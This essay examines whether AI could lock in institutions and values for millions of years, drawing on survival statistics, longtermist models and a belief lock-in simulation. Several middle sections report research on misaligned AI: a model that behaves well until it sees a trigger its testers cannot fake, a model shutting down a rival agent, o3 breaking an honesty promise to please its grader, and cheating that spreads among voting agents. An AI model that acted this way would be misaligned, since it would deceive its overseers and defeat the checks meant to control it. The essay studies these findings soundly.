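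Error-correcting codes achieve the same protection as full copies with much less storage. Computation is harder to protect than storage, because a small error in one step can spoil all the later ones. The simplest remedy is to run every step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The number of machines needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles it.

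All of this assumes that errors are independent. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that corrupts every copy at once. The chance that the charter survives 10,000 years is then about 37%, whether the fund keeps 11 copies or 11,000. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that a meteor would hit every part of a computer at the same time. They propose keeping copies in many distant places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. This seems right for hardware, since a disk failure in Norway does not make one in Chile more likely.

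### Goals that change through learning

Error correction ensures that a computer does what its program specifies, but it doesn't prevent an AI system from learning something that changes its goals while the program runs correctly. Suppose the AI that runs the pension fund reads a century of economics and concludes that raising children is a way of paying in. If all eleven copies have read the same books, they may all reach this conclusion, and comparing them would then reveal no discrepancy.

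Learning could change an AI system's goals if they aren't stored separately from the rest of the system. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking spread throughout the mind, and AI systems may be similar. Goals also depend on concepts that can lose their meaning. If medicine ended ageing, for example, the word "generation" in the charter might no longer have a clear meaning.

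Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several safeguards. The fund could often reset its systems to a thoroughly tested version, which would erase any drift since the test. For difficult decisions, it could start up the original AI, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for a ruling. Even a short briefing could slant the answer, so the fund might brief many copies in different ways and with the arguments in different orders. Rulings that depended on the order would be a sign of a problem.

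Some jobs require a system to learn for a long time. An AI engineer might need years of experience, for example, but copies with much less experience could check and approve each of its designs. These copies might not understand everything the engineer did, but they could block anything that looked catastrophic. If drift is random, so that some copies change and others don't, a majority vote among many copies with slightly different backgrounds would remove most of it. A vote would protect much less against an argument that persuades nearly every copy that hears it.

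The institution could also test its systems by simulating emergencies and temptations, but a disloyal system might behave well until it met a situation that the testers could not fake. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of a system that waits until it sees the factors of a very large number, which are hard to find but easy to check. They hope that tools for reading an AI system's internal computations would reveal such a plan.

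If everything else failed, the institution could keep its systems away from troublesome ideas, and in the extreme case ban philosophy or halt technological progress. This would probably work, but the safeguards against drift would also prevent the institution from correcting mistakes in its original rules. A less informed copy that rejects a conclusion because it breaks those rules cannot distinguish a corrupted, better-informed counterpart from one that has found a real mistake. If the charter's definition of a household unfairly excluded a tenth of the population, for example, the checks would keep that definition in place.

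### Evidence from current AI systems

It is an empirical question whether developers can give AI systems the goals they intend and keep those goals in place, although today's systems are only a rough guide to AGI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that an institution seeking stability has an easier task than AI developers in general. It needs only human-level AI, it can accept values close to its own, and it can use slow and expensive methods if it is powerful enough to ban competing systems. They also think ordinary politics would probably not return if nobody learns to control advanced AI. They expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge instead, which could be a different kind of lock-in.

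Some researchers have become more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Optimists point out that models absorb much of human morality from the text they learn from, and that developers can correct their mistakes from one model to the next. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

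A permanent charter is meant to rule out corrections, so the chance to correct mistakes is less reassuring in its case. However, the institution could start with modest safeguards and improve them for decades before making anything permanent.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the claim as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher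 risk.

Their review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. It still bears on the argument, because an AI-run institution would need very capable systems, and the main reason for thinking that current models are safe would not apply to those systems.

Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one test, several AI agents competed in a shared workspace, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 model shut down a rival agent. Anthropic designed the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in normal use. But an institution that relies on AI systems to supervise each other would have to rule out such behaviour.

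More direct evidence about goals comes from reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores a model's attempts and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave the copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking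 an explicit promise to be honest.

A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had therefore made the model considerably more responsive to what the grader rewarded. These versions had received no safety training, and the experiments mostly involved coding, so the figures do not describe finished products.

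A model that seeks approval will pass most tests of loyalty, which is a problem for a long-lasting institution. The model might even serve the pension charter well for as long as its supervisors did. But if the fund trained those supervisors in the same way, they would be seeking the approval of their own supervisors, and so on up to the top. Somewhere in that chain, the institution needs a system whose goal is to uphold the charter itself, and ordinary behavioural tests are poor at identifying one.

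Another kind of evidence about the majority vote comes from Vaid (2026). *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy the test, but allowed them to stop and report the problem. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

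If eleven agents each had an independent 7% probability of cheating, a majority would cheat in about one in 25,000 votes. At 94%, a majority would almost certainly cheat. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on whether the voters can see each other's work. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman specify independent judgments, and an institution could keep its voters apart. But it would also want them to share discoveries and warnings, and Vaid found that cheating spreads through such channels. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

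The experiments also tested something close to the other two safeguards, and resets helped. Agents that went straight on to a second problem cheated on it 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first, and 32% of the time if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A reset removes what an agent has picked up, but it cannot make the agent better than it was at the start.

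An AI reviewer using the same model as the workers approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed on the shared record, and 34% of the workers who saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents were more effective. In teams with one cheater whose work carried no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. An institution could therefore circulate warnings early and perhaps remove rejected work from view.

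Models also differed in how susceptible they were. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, which suggests that AI is not inevitably susceptible. Still, 84 honest results are compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%, at the 95% confidence level. For an institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its failure rate (the chance that it ends or changes fundamentally in a given year) must be no higher than about 7 in 10 million. Developers could run millions of short simulations to look for failures that rare, but these would be unlikely to reveal changes that take decades of learning to develop.

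### Dominance and competition

To last for millions of years, an institution must survive natural disasters as well as keep its goals stable. Ord estimated the risk that natural disasters will destroy humanity or its prospects at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, the chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years is about 37%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI systems would be far more likely to survive than people, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole planet mainly by filling the air with dust, which kills crops. AI systems do not need food, and could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the air cleared. If this made the risk a hundred times smaller, the chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years would rise to 99%.

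They also consider how a dominant institution could prevent rebellion. At 2022 prices, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses costs roughly $10 an hour, so using it to watch one person constantly would cost $87,600 a year. If the price of computing fell tenfold each decade, a rate within the past range they report, this would fall to $876 a year after twenty years. They think so much surveillance would be unnecessary, since the institution would mainly need to stop people from building powerful weapons or leaving for space. They are most uncertain about hacking, because one successful attack on a highly centralised world might disrupt all of it.

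The strongest doubts are about whether any power would become dominant at all. Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most causes of change, including ageing, natural disasters and a government's limited ability to control what people do. But he sees no particular reason why it would end competition between societies, which could still attack or threaten each other.

The economist Robin Hanson, whose *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) disputes MacAskill's earlier account of lock-in, has made this objection. As Karnofsky summarises his argument, the population would grow until its members had to work almost constantly to survive. Competition would then favour the hardest-working and most aggressive beings, whatever anyone had wanted to preserve.

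Karnofsky replies that competition might end. The first country to develop advanced AI could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology within months. Rival powers might agree to divide up space, or settlements there might be easier to defend than to attack. He adds that Hanson's future would be predictable in important ways. That makes it a kind of lock-in under the definition based on uncertainty, but it hardly supports the argument about AI-run institutions, because nobody can choose a charter and expect it to last if competition determines which values survive.

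Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that competition might not favour any particular values, because AI systems with very different final goals could be equally good at gaining wealth and power. But many of the safeguards they describe would put an institution at a competitive disadvantage. A state that resets its AI systems, checks every new design several times and avoids dangerous ideas will probably develop more slowly than a rival that does none of this. The safeguards against drift are therefore practical mainly for an institution that already has no serious rivals, so the third premise depends on the fourth.

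According to MacAskill, several powers could each keep their own values without any of them ruling the world if defence became much easier than attack. He thinks defence could gain this advantage after people settle space, because star systems might be very hard to conquer. Whoever held a star system first could keep it indefinitely, and the method of allocating star systems, such as an auction or first come, first served, would have effects for as long as civilisation lasted.

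Castles and trenches also gave defenders an advantage, but new weapons eventually overcame it. A defensive advantage would be permanent only if it lasted until there were no more weapons to invent. Even then, it would protect a society only from force. If Caplan is right about the Soviet Union, the sight of happier people elsewhere can undermine a regime even if no army could defeat it.

### Immortal rulers and designed successors

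Values could also last because the people who hold them survive. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime might last indefinitely.

But an immortal ruler could still change their mind, and the copies might come into conflict, since each would want power for itself. Self-modification, which MacAskill discusses, could reduce these risks. In future, people may be able to edit their own beliefs and desires directly. A religious zealot might choose to become so certain of a faith that no evidence could weaken it, or a party member might adopt a permanent loyalty to the party to prove their commitment. Some desires would be self-preserving, such as the wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep that wish.

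People who don't want to live forever could instead design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and thinks parents may become able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely approved of the regime, without needing spies or prisons. Views could also become fixed in a free society. If moral progress comes partly from young people growing up to disagree with their elders, as Max Planck suggested of progress in science, parents who passed on their own views perfectly might end it without meaning to.

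Designing successors, like building AI-run institutions, requires the ability to give a mind the goals one intends. The findings of Højmark and colleagues suggest that this ability is still unreliable, so a ruler who tried to create loyal subjects today might get subjects who were good at appearing loyal. Modifying biological brains is further off because it would also require a much better understanding of neuroscience.

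### Whether reflection would lead to the same values

Even a stable future might not depend on who shaped it. If moral questions have correct answers that careful thinkers eventually find, institutions that start with different values could end up with the same ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that this is possible. They concede that, if so, their claim that many different values could be made to last would be false for institutions willing to pursue philosophical questions to any conclusion, though it would still hold for those that refused.

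If reflection would lead people to converge on better values, the important question would be whether a society allows that reflection, and the answer could itself be locked in. MacAskill thinks a global dictatorship would make reflection less likely, because moral progress often comes from open debate, in which people have to answer objections, and a dictator could avoid hearing them.

There is little evidence on whether values would converge. People still disagree about ethics after centuries of argument, but they have had short lives, limited information and interests to defend. Convergence, if it happens, may need more time and freedom than an institution worried about drift would allow, because its supervisors would see a change of values, even after long reflection, as the drift they were meant to prevent.

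### How confident the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storing values and resisting disruption solid, and are less certain of their arguments about giving AI systems the right goals and preventing drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but admit that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could be stable for millions of years, since it could give up growth and new technology altogether. Lasting a trillion years would require space travel, and might bring encounters with aliens or unforeseen physical events. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

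These are estimates of what is feasible, and the chance that it will happen is lower. Suppose trillion-year stability has a 20% chance of being feasible and, if it is, there is a 10% chance that somebody powerful enough tries to achieve it and succeeds. The probability that it happens is then 2%. The 10% is an illustration, and the essay gives no figure for it.

The essay does give some reasons to think people will try to build such long-lasting institutions. AI could speed up change so much that leaders would need far more stability just to stay safe during their own lifetimes, and MacAskill adds that leaders could use a short period of secure power to prepare for a longer one. Rival states might also jointly design AI systems to enforce a treaty that neither could otherwise trust the other to keep. The essay treats the difficulty of reaching such agreements as a larger obstacle than the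 cost of stability.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also note that if a society has the same small chance of becoming locked in every year, it will almost certainly become locked in eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% after a thousand years and 95% after three thousand. A society could avoid this by making lock-in ever less likely, but they argue that keeping it permanently unlikely would itself require some stability. This is true, but it makes the prediction less informative, because a lasting commitment to openness would count as stability just as a dictatorship would.

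MacAskill is more willing to estimate likelihood. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The reduction would be smaller if competition in the world Hanson describes wore away early differences between societies, or if societies converged through reflection, because the long-run outcome would then depend less on what anyone does now.

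## How long institutions have lasted and what would change that

How far AI would have to cut the risks that ended past governments depends on how large those risks were. Researchers have measured them for constitutions, empires and rulers with survival analysis, the method medical statisticians use to study how long patients live. If the failure rate, the yearly chance of ending or being transformed, stays at *h*, the chance of lasting *t* years is

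(1 − *h*)ᵗ

If 1% of institutions end each year, half are gone after 69 years, and about 4 in 100,000 last a thousand years. By the same calculation, an institution with an even chance of lasting a million years would need a yearly chance of ending of 7 in 10 million.

### Constitutions

Thomas Jefferson thought that constitutions should expire after nineteen years, so that one generation could not bind the next. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, reports that only half of national constitutions have lasted longer than that. A constant failure rate of about 3.6% a year would also end half of them within nineteen years.

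While the project was still under way, the University of Illinois News Bureau reported that it covered some 760 constitutions written since the American one took effect in 1789. Their average age was 16 years, and Ginsburg spoke of "a lot of infant mortality". Such averages should be read with care because nobody knows how long the constitutions still in force will last. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions Like Marriage* (2009) uses a better measure, the failure rate at each age, which counts constitutions still in force for the years they have already survived.

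At a 3.6% annual risk of ending, a constitution would have less than a 2 in 10,000 chance of lasting 237 years, as the US Constitution has. Even if all 760 constitutions dated from 1789, there would be only about a one in eight chance that any survived today. Some constitutions are therefore probably sturdier than others, and Elkins and his co-authors find that good design can lower the risk substantially. An earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), treats ambitious executives as a principal threat and finds that wars and other crises also destabilise constitutions. An unamendable pension charter is a defence against ambitious executives but would not prevent a war.

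### Empires and states

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that the failure rate of empires did not depend on their age, so an empire that had stood for five centuries was as likely to fail in any given year as a new one. The study covered only 41 empires. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the analysis with 168 and found the same pattern. Those empires lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210. The average corresponds to a failure rate of about 1 in 300 a year.

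Ciliberti's statistical test found no significant departure from a constant rate, but the test was lenient because he estimated the average lifespan from the same data he was testing. The fit is also worst for the longest-lived empires, which matter most here. A constant rate predicts that about six of the 168 empires would last a thousand years, and at least five did. But it predicts only 0.2 lasting two thousand years, and the list includes two that lasted about that long, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India.

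A larger study, of 324 premodern states, reached a different conclusion. Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and his colleagues found that a state's risk of collapse rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The website Resilience quotes the team as finding this in both of the databases they used. The results may differ partly because one study counts empires and the other counts states, many of which never became empires. Gaps in the record may also contribute, because states that fell within a few years left fewer traces, and leaving them out makes young states look safer than they were.

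Even a constant failure rate for a whole group can hide change in its members. Suppose half of all new states have a failure rate of 2% a year and the other half 0.2%. The group's rate starts at 1.1% but falls to about 0.45% after a century, because most of the fragile states have gone. If the observed rate stays flat, either states hardly differ in sturdiness or each one becomes more fragile as it ages. *The mortality of companies* describes two proposed reasons why firms might become more fragile with age. A firm may accumulate rules that make it less agile, or adapt so closely to its surroundings that it cannot cope when they change. An institution designed never to change seems especially exposed to the second problem.

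### Rulers

Systems of government last much longer than the individual rulers who run them. *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, finds that the reigns of China's emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years.

| What ends | Half are gone after | Failure rate, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese emperor's reign | 10 years | 6.7% a year |
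| A national constitution | 19 years | 3.6% a year |
| An empire | about 210 years | 0.3% a year |
| An institution with an even chance of lasting a million years | 1 million years | 0.00007% a year |

Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would add four years to the average dictator's rule comes from a similar analysis, which he described to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He fitted a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor such as age multiplies the risk of losing power, to databases of political leaders and then removed the effect of age. Average tenure rose by only a third, from about twelve years or a little more, because most dictators lose power to people close to them.

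Caplan, in contrast, estimated an 80% chance that an ageless Stalin would still have ruled Russia in 2018. Stalin died in 1953, so this implies a failure rate of about 1 in 300 a year, roughly that of an empire. With an average tenure of sixteen years and a constant failure rate, the chance would be about 2%. It should be somewhat higher for Stalin because he had already survived the dangerous early years of his rule.

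Sandberg's average is a poor guide to rare cases. If 2% of ageless dictators ruled for another thousand years, they alone would raise the average by twenty years. No leader in his data lived long enough to show whether that could happen, so the model has to extrapolate from leaders who aged.

A dictator's death also usually leaves the regime in place, according to *When Dictators Die* (2016). The paper counted 55 dictators in the world, 11 of them aged 69 or older. This limits how much longer regimes would last if people stopped ageing, though a successor may change a regime's policies, as Caplan argues happened in the Soviet Union. Democracies replace their leaders on a schedule. Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average age of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Sandberg suggests term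 limits for leaders if people stop ageing.

### Why lists of survivors mislead

If a million institutions had begun a thousand years ago and each had a 1% chance of failing each year, about 43 would still exist by luck alone. Someone writing a book about those 43 would probably credit their survival to wise founders or a flexible structure. A researcher could make the same mistake about the Catholic Church or the University of Oxford, which people often cite as evidence that institutions can last. To find out whether a flexible structure helps, the researcher would also have to count the flexible institutions that failed.

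A survey of the institutions that exist at one moment also overrepresents long-lived ones. An institution that lasts a thousand years is a hundred times as likely to exist on a randomly chosen date as one that lasts ten. Lists of empires avoid this problem by including empires that have ended, but they cover only states that grew large, so they leave out those that failed early.

The results also depend on what counts as the same institution. Ciliberti's database treats the Roman Empire as a single entity despite its changes of ruling family, but lists each Chinese dynasty separately. If it treated China like Rome, imperial China would count as one entity that lasted more than two thousand years. Similarly, the pension fund's failure rate depends on whether a researcher considers the fund to end when its managers change, when the state that protects it falls, or only when it stops paying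 each generation back what it paid in.

### How far the failure rate would have to fall

If an institution failed at the same rate as Ciliberti's empires, AI would have to remove about 99.98% of its risk of collapse, roughly a 5,000-fold reduction, to give it an even chance of lasting a million years. If AI removed only 99% of the risk, by making officials loyal and ageless and coups nearly impossible, half of such institutions would still be gone after about 21,000 years. Even a minor cause of collapse that AI left untouched would therefore probably end an institution well before a million years.

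Historical data could never confirm a rate this low. To be 95% confident that an annual failure rate is below 7 in 10 million, we would need to observe more than four million institution-years without a single failure. Ciliberti's empires cover about 50,000 years in total, and each one that has ended counts as a failure. The case for such stability therefore has to rest on reasoning about causes, and survival statistics can only show how large a fall in the failure rate that reasoning must account for.

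### Lock-in escape velocity

A group seeking a million years of security could build it up in stages. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can probably hold power for only 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks a group might achieve it before the technology for permanent control exists.

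His essay has no formula for this, but the idea is easy to make precise. Let *q*₁ be the chance of losing power in the first period, *q*₂ in the second, and so on. The chance of surviving *n* periods is

(1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × … × (1 − *q*ₙ)

Because each period is twice as long as the last, 17 of them cover about 1.3 million years. The outcome depends on how the chance of failure changes from one period to the next:

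| Chance of failure in successive periods | Still in power after 17 periods | In power indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 17% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the period's number) | 70% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (halving each time) | 81% | 81% |

Power has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the failure chances add up to a finite number and none of them is 100%. When they halve each time, they add up to 20%. In the middle row, they shrink towards zero so slowly that their sum grows without limit, so the regime eventually falls.

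These are demanding assumptions. Even a constant 10% chance of failure per period requires the annual failure rate to halve from each period to the next, falling from about 1% in the first decade to less than 2 in 10 million in the seventeenth period. If the annual rate instead stayed at 1 in 300, as for past empires, the chance of failure would grow from 3% in the first ten years to 42% in the fifth period, which lasts 160 years.

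Rulers sometimes use power to make themselves safer. Sandberg finds that a new dictator's risk of losing power is high at first and then falls as the dictator removes rivals. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that leaders who take power in a coup last about 5.4 years on average, while those who unlawfully extend their power from within office last about 10.8 years afterwards. Some of that gap must exist because only leaders who are already fairly secure can attempt such an extension. In Sandberg's data the risk eventually rises again, partly because of ageing. Neither Ciliberti nor Scheffer's team finds that states become safer over the centuries.

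Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, suggest why entrenchment might undermine itself. In their model, factions choose between accepting the status quo and rebelling at some loss to themselves. A little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but once enough political inequality has built up, the same amount can bring the state down suddenly. The state is therefore least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise data, so they tested the model by varying its assumptions. Ciliberti's findings fit it loosely, since empires that lasted less than three centuries typically lost no territory before they fell. But loyal AI soldiers would take away the factions' option to rebel, and the model would no longer apply.

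MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have done enough for some of their values to last indefinitely, if the United States leads in AI and builds institutions on liberal principles. The Constitution's long life makes this conceivable, but it is weak evidence that founders can plan such an outcome, because the Constitution is the longest-lived of hundreds.

### The wash-out objection

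Many critics doubt that anyone can predictably influence the distant future. The pension charter might matter for centuries, they would argue, but over millions of years wars, discoveries and new ideals would leave the world much the same whether or not anyone had signed it. They often make an exception for human extinction, which seems impossible to reverse.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models how much this weakens the case for longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health, which he expects to provide 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is reducing the risk of human extinction, for which he counts only the benefits that come at least a thousand years from now.

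Those benefits last until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event. It can undo a success, as when a later catastrophe kills everyone whom the money saved, or it can make up for a failure, as when another intelligent species evolves after humans die out. In either case, the original effort no longer makes a difference. If humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the effort is

EV = *p* × *v* × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = *p* × *v* × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*

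Here *p* is how much the money raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, *v* is the value of civilisation per year, *r* is the expected number of nullifying events per year, and *T* is the 500 million years that Earth stays habitable. Unless *r* is tiny, the result is close to *pv* / *r*, so halving *r* roughly doubles it.

In a second version, civilisation spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars it has reached grows roughly with the cube of time, so a tenfold fall in *r* can raise the value ten-thousandfold. With the public health programme worth 1, the results are:

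| Nullifying events per year | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if it settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The effort to prevent extinction beats public health if the yearly failure rate is below about 1.35 in 10,000 with space settlement, or 1.2 in 100 million without it. The historical failure rate of empires is 25 times the first threshold and 280,000 times the second.

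Few of the inputs are measurements. Astronomers can estimate the number of stars in the Milky Way, and the charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated the cost of saving a life, but *p* comes from a deliberately pessimistic guess that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 in 100 trillion. Tarsney says his figure of 300 million people around each star is fairly arbitrary, and he does not try to estimate *r*. If *p* were 1 in 10 billion and civilisation on Earth were worth a hundred times more per year, the effort would be the better option for any *r* below 6 in 1,000, even if humanity never left Earth. That threshold is higher than the failure rate of past empires, so the conclusion can change without new evidence about how long things last.

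Uncertainty about *r* strengthens the case for longtermism on average. Tarsney shows that the effort is worth at least 47 times as much as public health if space settlement has a 1 in 1,000 chance and, given settlement, a rate of at most 1 in a million also has a 1 in 1,000 chance. But nearly all of that value comes from the one-in-a-million chance that both conditions hold, and he considers it an open question whether such slim chances should determine what people do. The same arithmetic applies to an official who is 99% sure that the pension fund will fail as often as empires do, and who sees a 1% chance that its failure rate is low enough to give it an even chance of lasting a million years. The official must then give the fund a 0.5% chance of lasting that long, all of it from the possibility for which history offers no evidence.

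Tarsney concludes that the objection is serious but not fatal, and that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions. He expects *r* to be higher for reforms of institutions and values, because later generations can more easily undo them, or make the same reforms themselves if the first attempt fails. Survival statistics measure only how long reforms last before they are undone, not whether someone else would have made them later. Even if the pension charter lasted a million years, signing it would make little lasting difference if a later government would have adopted the same charter anyway.

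### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill first questions whether extinction deserves its special status. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none does, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens will settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives here, and he estimates that if the replacements were as good as humans, preventing it would be worth perhaps 75% less than it first seems. The same reasoning applies to an AI takeover, which would probably leave behind a civilisation of AI systems. Anyone who thinks that would be worse than a human future is already judging which kind of civilisation is better in the long run.

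MacAskill also argues that constant change in the past does not mean constant change in the future. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but always settles in a slot. The comparison assumes that something is slowing history down, as friction slows the ball, but there is no sign of this in the survival data so far. The reigns of Chinese emperors, for example, followed the same distribution for over two thousand years. MacAskill replies that AI would slow change by removing limits that applied to every earlier ruler, and data from before AI cannot show whether he is right. He adds that people have always tried to entrench their power and beliefs, from the crusade that helped to eradicate Catharism in medieval France to the purges of the twentieth century, so some will probably try again once they have better tools.

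He quantifies this view by estimating that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the long-run future will be either good or bad, with equal probability. The variance falls by a third if events this century move the chance of a good future to either 79% or 21%. It also falls by a third, on average, if there is a one-in-three chance that events this century fully determine the outcome and a two-in-three chance that they leave the odds unchanged.

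MacAskill gives the figure as his own judgement and does not derive it from a model. The closest supporting data are forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus, which in August 2025 put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Those forecasts cover when AGI will arrive, not whether anyone would use it to make an institution permanent. The estimate also does not distinguish between a century that changes the odds of different outcomes and one that might settle the outcome entirely. A government would prepare for these differently, since many modest improvements to institutions would be worthwhile in the first case, while preventing or shaping a single decisive event would matter most in the second.

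## Simulations and usage data on AI and human beliefs

Institutions depend partly on what people believe, and AI may change those beliefs long before it runs a government. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He, Tejasveer Chugh and Max Kleiman-Weiner, studies this with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations. It uses "lock-in" narrowly, to mean that a population becomes confident in a false belief. Developers train chatbots on what people write, people learn from those chatbots, and developers train new chatbots on what those people then write. An initially popular view could gain support with each cycle without any new evidence for it.

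### A model of citizens and a shared adviser

Suppose 100 citizens want to know how much their pension fund can afford to pay out each year. In every round, each citizen makes a private observation that is right on average but imprecise. If each citizen just averaged their own observations, they would all get closer to the correct figure over time. But they also consult one AI adviser, which makes its own observations and takes account of what the citizens believe.

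Everyone has an estimate and a level of confidence, which the model measures as the number of observations the estimate seems to rest on. A trust weight sets how much of someone else's confidence counts. With a weight of 0.1, a citizen treats an AI estimate that seems to rest on 500 observations as if it were worth 50. If *h* is a citizen's confidence after *t* rounds, *a* is the AI's, and *N* is the number of citizens plus the AI, then

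*h*(*t* + 1) = (*t* + 1) + λ₂ *a*(*t*)

*a*(*t* + 1) = (*t* + 1) + (*N* − 1) λ₁ *h*(*t*)

Here λ₁ is the AI's trust in each citizen and λ₂ is each citizen's trust in the AI. The first term on the right counts a party's own observations, and the second counts what it has heard from others. Nobody tracks where second-hand evidence came from, so when the AI gives a citizen an estimate that already includes that citizen's earlier observation, the citizen counts the observation again.

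Putting the second equation into the first shows that a confidence of *h* comes back to the citizens two rounds later as (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂*h*. The echoes die away if the multiplier is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, so the threshold is

(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂ = 1

With *N* = 101 and both trust weights at 0.1, the multiplier is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly the threshold. A slight change in trust then makes a large difference:

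| Both trust weights | Evidence that returns after two rounds | What citizens end up believing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 81% | The truth, though they count each observation about five times |
| 0.10 | 100% | The truth, but they approach it more slowly |
| 0.11 | 121% | A figure that depends for good on the early observations |

In the last case, the first ten rounds keep about 61% of the total weight however long the process continues. Later observations can't outweigh the early ones because the early ones have been repeated for longer.

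These results are about the combined belief, which mixes private observations with what people hear from others. The printed theorem instead refers to the average of each person's private observations, which converges to the truth at any level of trust. This seems to be a notation error, since the proof uses the combined belief. The conference's page for *The Lock-in Hypothesis* lists no correction.

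The theorem also proves only that the final belief is not exactly true. With trust weights of 0.11, the lasting error is typically about 3% of the error in a single observation, because the errors in 100 citizens' early observations mostly average out. The citizens' confidence is a bigger problem than their error, since it grows so fast (exponentially) that new observations would hardly affect their beliefs if the fund's finances later changed.

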